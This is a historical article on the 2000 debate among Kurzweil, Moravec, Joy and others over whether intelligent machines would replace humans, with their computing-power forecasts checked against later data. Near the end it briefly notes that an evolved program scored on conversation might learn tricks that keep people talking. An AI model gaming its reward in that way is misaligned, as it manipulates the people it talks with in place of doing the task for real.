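# The 2000 debate among computer scientists over whether robots would replace humanity

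## The two books, the Wired article and the people involved

Around 2000, several prominent American computer scientists argued in public over whether intelligent machines would replace humans during the coming century. Replacement could mean that humans died out, lost their place in the economy to machines that worked better and more cheaply, or became machines themselves. In each case, humans would no longer be the leading intelligent species. The argument grew out of two books, Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and Hans Moravec's *Robot*, which predicted that machines would overtake people within decades. Bill Joy responded to them in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, and on April 1 Douglas Hofstadter brought all three men to Stanford University for an afternoon debate.

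### The four principals

Kurzweil was an inventor and businessman who had built a reading machine for the blind and a line of electronic keyboards, and had founded companies in speech recognition and music synthesis. He had published an earlier book of forecasts, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, in 1990. Moravec built and studied mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. Tech Monitor described him as a principal research scientist there in its notice of the two books.

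Joy became known for writing software that other programmers used every day. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he recalled that as a graduate student at Berkeley he sent out programs he had written, including the text editor vi, and that these grew into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. He then joined the other founders of Sun Microsystems, a workstation maker, where he helped design three microprocessor architectures and became chief scientist. This record affected how his article was received, because it was hard to see him as an enemy of technology.

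Hofstadter was a professor of cognitive science at Indiana University and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a widely read book on minds, mathematics and self-reference. He organised and moderated the Stanford meeting.

### Two books on machines that overtake people

Moravec had already made his case in *Mind Children* (1988). The title was his name for intelligent machines, which he regarded as humanity's descendants. In *Robot*, he updated and expanded that book and predicted that robots would match human intelligence in less than fifty years.

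Accounts differ on when the two books were published. The organisers of the Stanford meeting dated both to 1999, in an announcement that survives in a message from the computer pioneer Engelbart (2000), *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. Killheffer also dated both to 1999 in *Books*, a column in *Fantasy & Science Fiction*, but Casti (1999) dated both to 1998 in *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, a joint review for *Nature*. The list on Moravec's website, *Book Reviews of ROBOT*, gives 1998 for *Robot* and includes a *Washington Post* review of 8 November 1998. Kurzweil's book was still forthcoming that autumn, and the *New York Times* reviewed the two together on 3 January 1999, so Kurzweil's must have appeared at about the turn of the year. The books reached readers together, and in March 1999 the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?* grouped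 them with a third new book on the same theme, by Neil Gershenfeld of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Both men based their forecasts on exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (Penguin edition, 2000), Kurzweil retells the old story of the inventor who asks for one grain on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, and double the previous number on each square after that. After *n* doublings a quantity has grown by a factor of 2ⁿ, so the tenth square takes 512 grains and the sixty-fourth takes about nine billion billion. Someone who watches only the early squares will see very little happening.

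The doubling everybody had in mind was Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, a former head of Intel who formulated it in the mid-1960s. Strictly, it is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People also used the name for the growth of computing power in general, but they gave different rates. Kurzweil (2001), in *The 21st Century*, reasoned that power quadruples every two years because smaller transistors also run twice as fast, since the electrons have less far to travel. The Berkeley philosopher John Searle, who reviewed Kurzweil's book for The New York Review of Books, described the law as a doubling of power for the same money every two years. Over twenty years, computing power would grow about a thousandfold at Searle's rate and about a millionfold at Kurzweil's.

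Kurzweil added a generalisation, the law of accelerating returns. He held that technological progress as a whole speeds up exponentially, and that when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over. According to the summary by the mathematician and intelligent-design advocate Dembski (2021), in *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, Kurzweil expected on this basis that within about thirty years people would be able to have their brains scanned and their minds copied into computers. This is usually called uploading, though speakers in 2000 also said "downloading".

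### What machines could do in 1999

Readers of the time had seen one spectacular success, IBM's computer Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to Searle in The New York Review of Books, the machine searched 200 million positions a second and followed the possible moves and countermoves to a depth of twelve. It scored each final position, worked back from those scores to score the earlier positions, and chose the move that led to the highest score. IBM's engineers claimed to use about 8,000 factors in the scoring. Nothing in the procedure carried over to ordinary work outside chess.

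Moravec had a longer list of what machines had done since 1988. They had driven vans across thousands of miles of public roads, found proofs that mathematicians had sought for half a century, and composed music that sophisticated listeners enjoyed. He credited much of this to computers about a hundred times as powerful as earlier ones. The list is fair evidence that the field was progressing again after three slow decades, but each task needed its own program.

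In a talk at Stanford, preserved on organism.earth as *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec said that no robot could yet manage an ordinary house. Inventors had wanted mechanical servants since the 1920s, he said, but the goal had "eluded us". In 1979 a research robot at Stanford, the Stanford Cart, needed about five hours to cross thirty metres of cluttered room. By 2000 research robots could run down hallways for about a day before they got lost or stuck. Companies had tried to sell automatic cleaning machines in the 1980s, but a specialist had to map every room for them, and it was cheaper to pay somebody the minimum wage to push the machine. A couple of hundred security robots patrolled warehouses. A robot vacuum cleaner that could find its own way around a house was still at the planning stage, and Moravec hoped to see one before 2010.

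He put his hopes in faster processors, whose speed he measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). A thousand MIPS had just become available to robot builders. That was enough for a machine to update a three-dimensional map of its surroundings about once a second, and Moravec, comparing computers with nervous systems, judged it about equal in power to a guppy's brain.

The forecasts were hard to believe. Joy wrote that in all his years of designing software and microprocessors, he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. After two decades of trying, he still could not make computers as reliable as he wanted.

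### From a hotel bar to Stanford

A chance conversation in the autumn of 1998 began to change Joy's mind. He was speaking at Telecosm, a technology conference that the writer George Gilder held at Lake Tahoe. Kurzweil also gave a talk there and then joined a panel with Searle. Dembski remembers moderating the discussion of Kurzweil's book. Joy missed the talk and the panel, but he was later sitting with Searle in the hotel bar when Kurzweil came over and the two panelists resumed their argument. Kurzweil said that progress would accelerate and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle answered that this could not happen, because the robots could not be conscious.

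Joy had always considered such talk science fiction, but this time it came from Kurzweil, an inventor he respected, who gave him a partial preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. After reading it, Joy thought Kurzweil had understated the dangers. A passage on how people might drift into dependence on machines troubled him most, and he then learned that Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose mail bombs had killed three people. At about the same time, he found Moravec's *Robot*. He showed friends passages from both books to see how they reacted, and flew to Los Angeles to consult one of them, the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis, over dinner. Hillis told him the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

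Kurzweil told the story of the bar himself in a November 2000 talk. He had expected his exchanges with Searle about consciousness to attract more attention, but fewer people cared about them.

A second conversation widened Joy's worry beyond robots. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as transistors, had become practical. Joy had expected Moore's law to run out in about 2010, but now he expected it to last another thirty years. The news also led him back to *Engines of Creation*, a 1980s book by Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom. Drexler's central idea was the assembler, a hypothetical molecule-sized machine that would build objects from individual atoms and could also build copies of itself. If every assembler made a copy, their number would double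 with each round of copying. Nobody had built one, but Joy thought the enabling breakthrough was quite likely within twenty years.

His article appeared about eighteen months after the meeting in the bar. In it, he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could together end the human species. He proposed limiting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, an approach he called relinquishment.

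The Stanford symposium followed at once, on Saturday 1 April 2000. Hofstadter had arranged it in response to the books, under the title "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The word "spiritual" echoes Kurzweil's title and, according to the announcement that Engelbart passed on, refers to the claim that computers will become creative and emotive as well as clever. Christine Peterson directed the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. A few days before the symposium, she circulated the notice and warned that Joy's article might make things "a bit heated".

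Five others joined Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy. Ralph Merkle worked on nanotechnology, Kevin Kelly was an editor at *Wired*, and the radio astronomer Frank Drake headed the SETI Institute, which searches for signs of intelligence elsewhere in the universe. John Holland and John Koza worked on programs that improve by a kind of breeding. Holland, of the University of Michigan, had invented the genetic algorithm, which starts with a population of candidate solutions, often random ones, and scores each. It then combines parts of the better ones into a new generation, adds a few random mutations, and repeats the cycle many times. Koza's genetic programming applies the same method to computer programs. Their work was directly relevant to the forecasts because it offered a way to produce software that no person had designed line by line.

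### Four questions under one title

The symposium's title combines several questions. Kelly noticed this and went through the title word by word, beginning with "2100", in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*. It is perhaps more useful to divide the debate by subject and ask whether people can build such machines, how soon they could do so, whether the machines would displace people, and whether anyone should try to stop the work. The answers need not go together, although speakers on every side often treated them as if they did.

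Kurzweil and Moravec had no doubt that people could build a human-level machine, one that does the full range of mental work that people do, and Joy had come to accept that they might be right. In The New York Review of Books, Searle assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil said they would, and denied only that running a program could make them conscious. Even if Searle was right, an unconscious machine could still take a person's job. His objection matters a great deal for uploading, though, because anyone who wants to live on as a copy needs the copy to be conscious.

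According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, written by an attendee, the Stanford speakers disagreed most about timing. Discussion of timing also easily turned into discussion of what to do. Kurzweil described a panel at Harvard where a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years off, so there was nothing to worry about. That conclusion assumes that a danger a century away calls for no action now. Kurzweil disputed only the date, replying that a hundred years of progress at the present rate would take about twenty-five years if the rate kept doubling every decade.

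Capable machines would not necessarily displace people. Joy feared human extinction. Moravec expected machines to succeed us and was content with that, as parents are when their children succeed them. Kurzweil thought people would merge with their machines, leaving no separate group of humans to be displaced, though Joy doubted that anyone who had done so would still be human.

Joy and Kurzweil disagreed outright about stopping the work. Kurzweil called relinquishing whole fields unfeasible and "basically totalitarian". But he agreed with Joy that the technologies were possible, and he said he tended to end up defending Joy when other people were on a panel with them. Someone would argue that the machines Joy worried about weren't feasible, and the discussion rarely got any further.

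## The argument from computing power

To predict when machines would reach human level, Kurzweil and Moravec estimated how many operations a second a human brain performs, then extrapolated the trend in computer prices to find when an ordinary machine could do as many. The price trend was fairly well documented in 2000, but the brain estimate was much less certain, and the two men used different methods to reach it.

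### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) offered a theory of why the trend would last in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 well-known calculators and computers of the twentieth century. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

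Kurzweil counted integrated circuits as the fifth technology to carry this growth in computing power, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off near its physical limits. Growth continues because engineers switch to a new technology. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

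The mechanism is feedback, since people use each generation of computers to design the next. In Kurzweil's model, computing power per dollar, *V*, is proportional to the knowledge of how to build computers, *W*. Knowledge in turn accumulates at a rate proportional to *V*. So *W* grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then let spending on computing grow exponentially too. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to spending times power, and the growth rate itself rises exponentially. He called this double exponential growth. (The formula he printed for this case works out to an exponential of time squared, which climbs more slowly.) The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century data does have the double exponential form:

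log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

It gives about 2.5 billion calculations a second for 2000 and about 10¹⁶ for 2023.

The model reproduces the curve, but Kurzweil built in the assumptions that produce it. Nothing in the equations ensures that a new technology is ready when an old one reaches its limits. He based that assumption on four earlier transitions between computing technologies and on an analogy with biological evolution. He also addressed the usual objection that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. He replied that technological evolution draws on its own accumulated order and on human ingenuity in changing markets, and he did not expect it to reach physical limits in this century.

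### Two estimates of the brain

Kurzweil estimated the brain's power by counting its parts. He took 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, and supposed that every connection performs 200 calculations a second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

He considered this estimate conservatively high. His fitted curve reaches that level for $1,000 in about 2023, but elsewhere in the same essay he wrote that personal computers would reach it by around 2020, the date Tech Monitor had reported from his book.

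Kurzweil (1992) used the same estimate of the brain's computing power in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a magazine column, and predicted that a personal neural computer would match it in 2012. He started from a specialised Ricoh machine that was 150 million times slower than the brain by his estimate. He assumed that the number of computing elements and their speed would each double every 18 months, so that computing power would quadruple in that time and grow a thousandfold every seven and a half years. By 1999 his predicted date was eight years later. His brain estimate had not changed, so the delay came entirely from his hardware forecast.

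Moravec avoided counting connections. He had spent his career writing vision programs for robots, and he looked for a piece of nervous tissue that did a job he knew how to program. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online excerpt from *Robot*, chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its output cable, the optic nerve, has about a million fibres, and each reports on edges or movement in one patch of the image. The retina handles about ten such images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one comparable detection. The calculation then runs:

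1. A million detections at 100 instructions each take 100 million instructions.
2. Ten images a second make that a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so it needs about 100 million MIPS, which is 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The third step is the riskiest. Scaling by the neuron counts in the same chapter (100 million in the retina, 100 billion in the brain) would give only a million MIPS, a hundredth of the estimate based on volume. Moravec preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The method also assumes that the rest of the brain is as easy to imitate, gram for gram, as the retina, whose function researchers understand best. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called the method a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came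 along.

Moravec had revised his own estimate twice. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and circuits and got 10¹² operations a second. In the 1980s he introduced the retina comparison, scaled it up by neuron count, and got 10¹³. Scaling by volume instead raised the estimate to 10¹⁴. It had risen a hundredfold in about 25 years, but computing costs were falling fast enough to keep the predicted arrival date within the first third of the new century.

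Moravec offered two cross-checks on his estimate that the brain runs at 100 million MIPS. The first was memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and if each stores one byte, that makes 100 million megabytes. Computers tend to have about a megabyte of memory for each MIPS, which again gives 100 million MIPS. This is suggestive at best, because the ratio reflects what computer buyers find convenient, as Moravec more or less conceded. The second check, in his *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), was Deep Blue's chess match with Kasparov. The Foresight Institute later rated Deep Blue at about 3 trillion operations a second, for chess only. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, so the match supports his estimate only if a champion can apply about a thirtieth of his brain's computing power to chess.

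Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's because the two men wanted the computer to reproduce different things. Kurzweil allowed 200,000 calculations a second for every neuron. Moravec allowed 1,000 instructions a second, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at a time without modelling any of them. At Stanford he acknowledged that working at the level of neurons, as Kurzweil wanted to, gives a larger number.

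The two men still arrived at similar dates. Kurzweil assumed in his projections from 2000 onwards that specialised circuits would perform connection calculations at least 100 times more cheaply than an ordinary processor. His target was 200 times higher than Moravec's, but with hardware 100 times cheaper, reaching it required only one more doubling. The agreement therefore depends a good deal on an assumption about chips that nobody was yet selling for this purpose.

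Both estimates could be too low. The Foresight Institute assumed up to 10,000 connections per neuron and up to 100 firings a second, and with those figures Kurzweil's method yields 10¹⁷ calculations a second. Dettmers (2015), a machine-learning researcher, argued that counting connections and firings leaves out much of what neurons do. He wrote that neurons learn even when they do not fire, because proteins and local electric potentials process information inside the cell. This objection is stronger against Kurzweil than against Moravec, who asked only what program would give the same output.

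Kurzweil thought errors in estimating the brain's complexity hardly mattered. In a panel discussion printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Edward Rothstein suggested to him that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more complex than he thought. Kurzweil answered that a thousandfold error would delay his forecast by nine years, a millionfold error by seventeen, and a billionfold error by twenty-six. These figures are right if computing power doubles in less than a year, so his confidence about the brain depended on his confidence about hardware. If computing power doubles every two years, the delays are about 20, 40 and 60 years.

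### Seventeen doublings

A high-end personal computer offered about 1,000 MIPS in 2000. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was 100,000 times as high, a gap of just under 17 doublings. Kurzweil's estimate of 20 billion MIPS was a little over 24 doublings away, without his allowance for specialised circuits.

| Time per doubling | Moravec's figure reached | Kurzweil's figure reached |
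|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2017 | 2024 |
| 18 months | 2025 | 2036 |
| 24 months | 2033 | 2048 |

According to Moravec, computing power for a given price doubled every year in the 1990s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every two years before that. Extrapolating from a different decade would move his predicted date by 16 years.

Published versions of Moravec's date for hardware matching the human brain varied accordingly. Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, a review for mathematicians, took a date of about 2020 from a graph in *Robot*. In the abstract of his 1998 paper, Moravec predicted that the hardware would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s, and in 2004 he gave a date of about 2030 for a $1,000 computer.

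Joy's hardware forecast was close to Kurzweil's and Moravec's. He wrote that with molecular electronics extending Moore's law, people could by 2030 build machines in quantity "a million times as powerful as the personal computers of today". A factor of a million is 20 doublings, so he was assuming one every 18 months. He thought this would be enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind. His judgement carries some weight because he designed hardware, but he took his estimates of the brain's computing power from Kurzweil and Moravec, whose conclusions alarmed him.

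### Moravec's four generations of robots

In his talk at Stanford, Moravec described a sequence of commercial products, with sales of each funding the next. He did not expect a human-level mind to appear as soon as a powerful enough processor was available.

Moravec expected industrial vehicles to come first. Within five years, he said, three-dimensional mapping would let ordinary factory workers teach a vehicle a new route by leading it through once. Research robots still relied on two-dimensional maps, and he estimated that three-dimensional ones would let them run for months without getting lost. This mattered commercially because customers routinely sent back robots that worked perfectly for a month and then rolled over somebody's foot or fell down the stairs, he wrote, whereas running for six months between mistakes "earned the machines a sick day". He thought there could be work for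 hundreds of thousands of such vehicles.

A robot vacuum cleaner was expected to follow before 2010. Once unpacked and switched on, it would explore and map the house and work out when nobody was home. It would return to a docking station to recharge and unload its dust, and a person would empty the bin about once a month. Larger machines with arms would then pick things up, scrub floors, and eventually clean windows and toilets.

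Moravec predicted that the "universal robot," a machine the size of a person that could run a different program for each chore, might arrive as early as 2010. He described four generations of it, about ten years apart, and gave the computing power for each in an article that December.

A first-generation robot, with 5,000 MIPS and roughly the mental capacity of a lizard, does only what its program covers. If something unexpected happens, it works badly or stops. A second-generation robot, with 100,000 MIPS and about the mental capacity of a mouse, can learn from experience. Its programs contain alternatives for each step, such as gripping a cup from above or below. Separate software modules send a positive signal when a job goes quickly and a negative one when the robot breaks something, and the robot increasingly chooses the alternatives that led to positive signals.

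Moravec's third-generation robot, at 5 million MIPS, about the level of a monkey, simulates its surroundings, including what objects are for and how people feel about them. It tries actions in the simulation before performing them in the house, and corrects the simulation whenever events turn out differently. Asked why it had put candles on the table, it could reply that its owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner. But its simulation covers only concrete things and people nearby. The fourth generation, which Moravec considers human-level, runs at 100 million MIPS and adds a reasoning program that draws abstractions from the simulation and tests its plans there.

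This schedule needed less growth in computing power than Moravec's price curve showed. Going from 5,000 to 100 million MIPS is a 20,000-fold increase, or a little over 14 doublings. Over thirty years, that is one doubling about every 25 months. The slack was sensible because, as Moravec noted, commercial mobile robots tended to use techniques about a decade after laboratories first tried them.

### The hardware forecasts against the record

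Computing power did not keep doubling every year. The Foresight Institute quotes a later text in which Moravec judged personal computers of 2008 about equal to a brain weighing a tenth of a gram, or around 7,000 MIPS by his conversion. Yearly doubling from 1,000 MIPS in 2000 would have produced more than 250,000 MIPS by then.

Graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many simple calculations at once, later became the main hardware for artificial intelligence. The research organisation Epoch AI found that between 2006 and 2021 their performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for the GPUs used in machine learning. Growth has since been faster. More recently, Epoch AI estimated that the performance of the AI chips people bought rose from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations a second per dollar in early 2023 to about 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025, an increase of 49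 percent a year, or a doubling every 21 months. If the rate has held, the figure for autumn 2026 is around 1.9 × 10¹².

At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations a second. Counting eight bit-operations as one operation on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format, gives about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. This reaches Moravec's figure for the brain a little before 2030, the date he gave in 2004. It is still more than 100 times too small for Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10¹⁶, and the total is 14 times too small even if every bit-operation counts as a full calculation. Kurzweil also projected that computing power per dollar would be doubling about every 11 months by 2025. At the actual rate, $1,000 should buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second sometime between 2032 and 2038.

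Joy's prediction of a millionfold increase in computing power looks surprisingly good. Operations per second rose 175,000-fold, from 10⁹ in 2000 to 1.75 × 10¹⁴ in 2025, and at a growth rate of 49 percent a year the increase would pass a million in about 2030. He was wrong about the means, since engineers achieved these gains with silicon chips and specialised designs, and the molecular transistors he expected never reached the market.

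These comparisons make the forecasts look somewhat more accurate than they were, because they set the general-purpose instructions of a 2000 processor against low-precision arithmetic on a chip built for little else. According to its notes, a related series, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), covers only theoretical peak performance and purchase price, leaving out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. However, $1,000 in 2000 was worth nearly twice as much as in 2025, and adjusting for this would narrow Kurzweil's gap by about one doubling.

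Memory fell further behind. In December 2000 Moravec expected 12.5 gigabytes (100 billion bits) of memory to be standard in computers within five years, but typical home computers in 2005 had a gigabyte or less. By his rule of a megabyte per MIPS, a human-level machine needs 100 terabytes, and $1,000 buys far less working memory than that.

Kurzweil also forecast that supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power by 2010. IBM's Sequoia reached a theoretical peak of 20 million billion operations a second in 2012, so his forecast was about two years too early.

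### The robots and the later dates

Moravec's prediction about robot vacuum cleaners was nearly right. The American company iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002, but the early models moved in semi-random paths and kept no map. Cleaners that mapped a home with lasers or cameras went on sale around 2010, and docking stations that emptied the dust took several more years to become common. Many of the mapping cleaners worked well enough with the flat maps that Moravec had found too unreliable for commercial use.

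In 2004 Moravec reported that Seegrid, the company he had helped to found, was building industrial vehicles that navigated by sight, using onboard computers that performed about a billion operations a second. This was still about the power of the processors of 2000, which were comparable to a guppy's brain.

The universal robot did not arrive in 2010. When the company 1X opened orders for a household humanoid in October 2025, it still planned for human operators to guide the machine remotely through chores it had not learned, so the lizard generation was at least fifteen years late. The hardware was not the obstacle, because by Moravec's reckoning an ordinary computer had passed 5,000 MIPS by 2008.

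Moravec was also wrong about the order of the generations. He placed abstract reasoning last because he thought the symbols in a reasoning program were meaningless until a robot could connect them with physical things. But programs that could hold a conversation and write essays and computer code reached the public in the early 2020s, before any robot could do general housework. They had learned mainly from text, a way of learning that his scheme did not include.

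Moravec was much more accurate about how such systems would learn. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything in a robot, to process large sets of training data and distil the results into programs for smaller machines to copy. AI developers now train and distribute their systems in much this way. But he wrongly thought that nobody would dedicate a $20 million computer to developing one artificial human while millions of real ones were available. Companies have spent far more than that on single training runs, so the price of a $1,000 computer has mattered less than either man assumed.

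Kurzweil has kept his main dates. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he wrote that the software of intelligence would be largely mastered by 2029, when an average personal computer would equal 1,000 brains. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he repeated that computers would pass the Turing test in 2029, meaning that people talking with them could not tell them from a person, and traced the prediction to his 1999 book. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he again gave 2029 as the date for human-level intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he expects the Singularity, when people multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, in 2045.

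The date forecast for human-level intelligence has not yet arrived. The accompanying hardware forecast, that $1,000 would buy the computing power of 1,000 brains in 2029, will almost certainly fail, because at the present rate $1,000 will buy less than a thousandth of that power by his measure. According to a timeline in the German computing magazine Computerwoche, computers were to simulate the entire human brain by 2025, but nobody has produced a simulation that thinks or behaves like a person.

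### From speed to ability

Moravec cited history as a reason to expect robots' abilities to grow with computer speed. He observed that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990. Computing became far cheaper, but laboratories used the savings to buy more machines instead of faster ones. The computers' power rose only in the 1990s, reaching 1,000 MIPS by 2000, and robots then began to do tasks they had failed at for decades. In 1980 a 1 MIPS computer turned about 20 pairs of camera images into a map of a few dozen points. Two decades later, with a thousand times the speed and memory, Moravec's program turned about 20 pairs into a map with 100,000 occupied cells.

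Moravec's adviser at Stanford, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had disagreed. He thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec recalled him joking that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". The mapping work suggests that both men were partly right. Slow computers clearly held the robots back, but Moravec also reported that in 1992 his group cut the computation needed for three-dimensional maps by a factor of 100 through better programming, which is equivalent to between six and seven doublings of computer speed.

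A count of operations measures computing capacity, which can be put to very different uses. Sequoia, which reached Kurzweil's figure in 2012, was used to simulate nuclear weapons. Moravec himself pointed out that a brain with the power of 100 million MIPS is slower at arithmetic than a 1950s computer, because its tens of billions of neurons process only one digit a second. He explained that evolution had organised the brain for seeing and moving. By the same reasoning, a computer as fast as a brain has a brain's abilities only if somebody finds the right organisation for it.

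In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil acknowledged that hardware capacity was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said that far fewer people now doubted the hardware forecast than when his book came out, and that the remaining argument was about whether the software would come.

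## The objection that software does not keep pace

A faster computer only runs the same program in less time, and in 2000 nobody had written a program that thought like a person. Holland pressed this objection hardest at Stanford. "Progress in software has not followed Moore's law," he told the audience, according to Slashdot. He believed that intelligent machines would come eventually, but not by 2100. His doubts deserved attention because he had invented the genetic algorithm, one of the main reasons to hope that computers might produce the missing software themselves.

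Case also saw little in the record of artificial intelligence to support the thesis of *Robot*. In November 2000 the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, published a long attack on the idea that faster chips would bring better programs.

### Prediction and theory

Holland said that predictions thirty years ahead always turned out wrong unless they had a strong theory behind them. Astronomers can date an eclipse centuries ahead because they know the laws of motion of the sun and moon. Moore's law does not support forecasts about minds in this way, because it describes a trend in manufacturing and does not predict what people will do with the transistors.

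Holland also thought engineers could not build an intelligent machine without theory. In *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, a report posted to a mailing list three days after the event, Linksvayer (2000) recalled him saying that people understood intelligence only slightly and would not get far without much better theory. Holland compared the problem to fusion power, where five decades of work and billions of dollars had not produced the desired result. Physicists understood the nuclear reactions well, but the hot gas in a reactor becomes turbulent, and they struggled to predict how the whole mass would behave. Similarly, someone who knows how a single neuron fires would still struggle to predict how the whole brain behaves.

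According to Linksvayer, someone asked Kurzweil and Moravec whether a computer of 2000 could run a mind designed a century later, when people knew how to design one. Both seemed to think that existing machines had too little storage or speed. Linksvayer accepted the point about storage but wondered why the mind could not run slowly. By Moravec's figures, a personal computer of 2000 was 100,000 times slower than a brain, so one second of thought would take about 28 hours. A mind that slow would be useless in practice, but it would still think. The computer would mainly lack a program, which nobody yet knew how to write.

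Speed matters more while people are still trying to work out the right program. Nobody gets complicated software right the first time, and on such a machine each new version would take about ten weeks to do a minute's worth of thinking. Moravec could therefore reply that faster computers help people find a design as well as run one. But a good design can greatly reduce the computing needed. An audience member mentioned a robot that walked using analogue feedback and only twelve transistors, whereas engineers had found it extremely hard to make robots with powerful digital computers walk.

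### Go, chess and the lizard

Holland's example was Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov at chess three years earlier, but the best Go programs still lost to ordinary club players. The attendee who wrote for Slashdot remembered Holland saying that Go has about 10³⁰ times as many positions as chess. The true ratio is much larger:

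1. Each of the 361 crossings can be empty, black or white, which allows 3³⁶¹, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷², arrangements.
2. About 1.2 percent of these are legal, leaving roughly 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ positions.
3. Chess has an estimated 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, so Go has about 4 × 10¹²⁵ times as many.

Holland's main point was that the number of possible arrangements on a Go board grows exponentially as rows and columns are added. A 20-by-20 board has 39 more crossings than the standard 19-by-19 board, which multiplies the number of arrangements by 3³⁹, or about 4 × 10¹⁸. Computing power would have to double almost 62 times to make up for this, compared with 17 times for Moravec's whole forecast. At one doubling every 18 months, that would take more than ninety years.

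The arithmetic is right, but it applies to a program that examines every position, and no successful chess program worked that way. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue would have needed more than 10²⁸ years to examine them all.

Deep Blue relied on looking ahead and scoring positions, and both were harder in Go. A player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so looking four moves ahead produces around 4 billion lines of play instead of 1.5 million. Scoring was the greater difficulty. A chess programmer can begin by adding up the value of the pieces, but all Go stones are alike, and their worth depends on whether the group they belong to will survive. Strong players could judge this at a glance but could not explain their judgment well enough for anyone to program it.

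Holland suggested that the problems a lizard faces are much more complicated than chess or Go, according to notes by Craig Kaplan reproduced in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000). These games have fixed rules, a fully visible board and a definite winner, whereas a lizard has to find food and avoid predators with only partial information and no feedback about which of its movements was the mistake. That may be why the lizard generation, the first on Moravec's schedule, came so late.

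### Evolving a program

One way around the shortage of theory was to let programs evolve. Holland's 1992 article *Genetic Algorithms* had presented this method as a way to solve complex problems that even the programs' creators did not fully understand.

For example, suppose the candidates are strings of eight binary digits, and the score, which Holland called fitness, is the number of ones. The strings 11110010 and 00101111 both score five. The program cuts each in the middle and swaps the halves, producing one child, 11111111, that scores eight and another, 00100010, that scores two. Higher-scoring strings get more offspring, so the first child spreads through the population and the second probably disappears. The program also occasionally flips a random digit, which can restore a value that the whole population has lost at that position.

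The programmer need not know the answer in advance, but must have a way to score every attempt. Scoring is trivial when it means counting ones, but it is hard even to say what the program should count when the goal is intelligence. If the score rewards conversation, evolution may favour tricks that keep people talking, and if it rewards solving puzzles, the result may be a program that only solves puzzles.

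Holland said that the right fitness measure and training environment were often unclear, and gave the evolution of an ecosystem as his example. A rabbit's fitness depends on the foxes, which are evolving too, so nobody can set a fixed target at the start. The environment also limits what can emerge, because nothing in an empty world favors cleverness.

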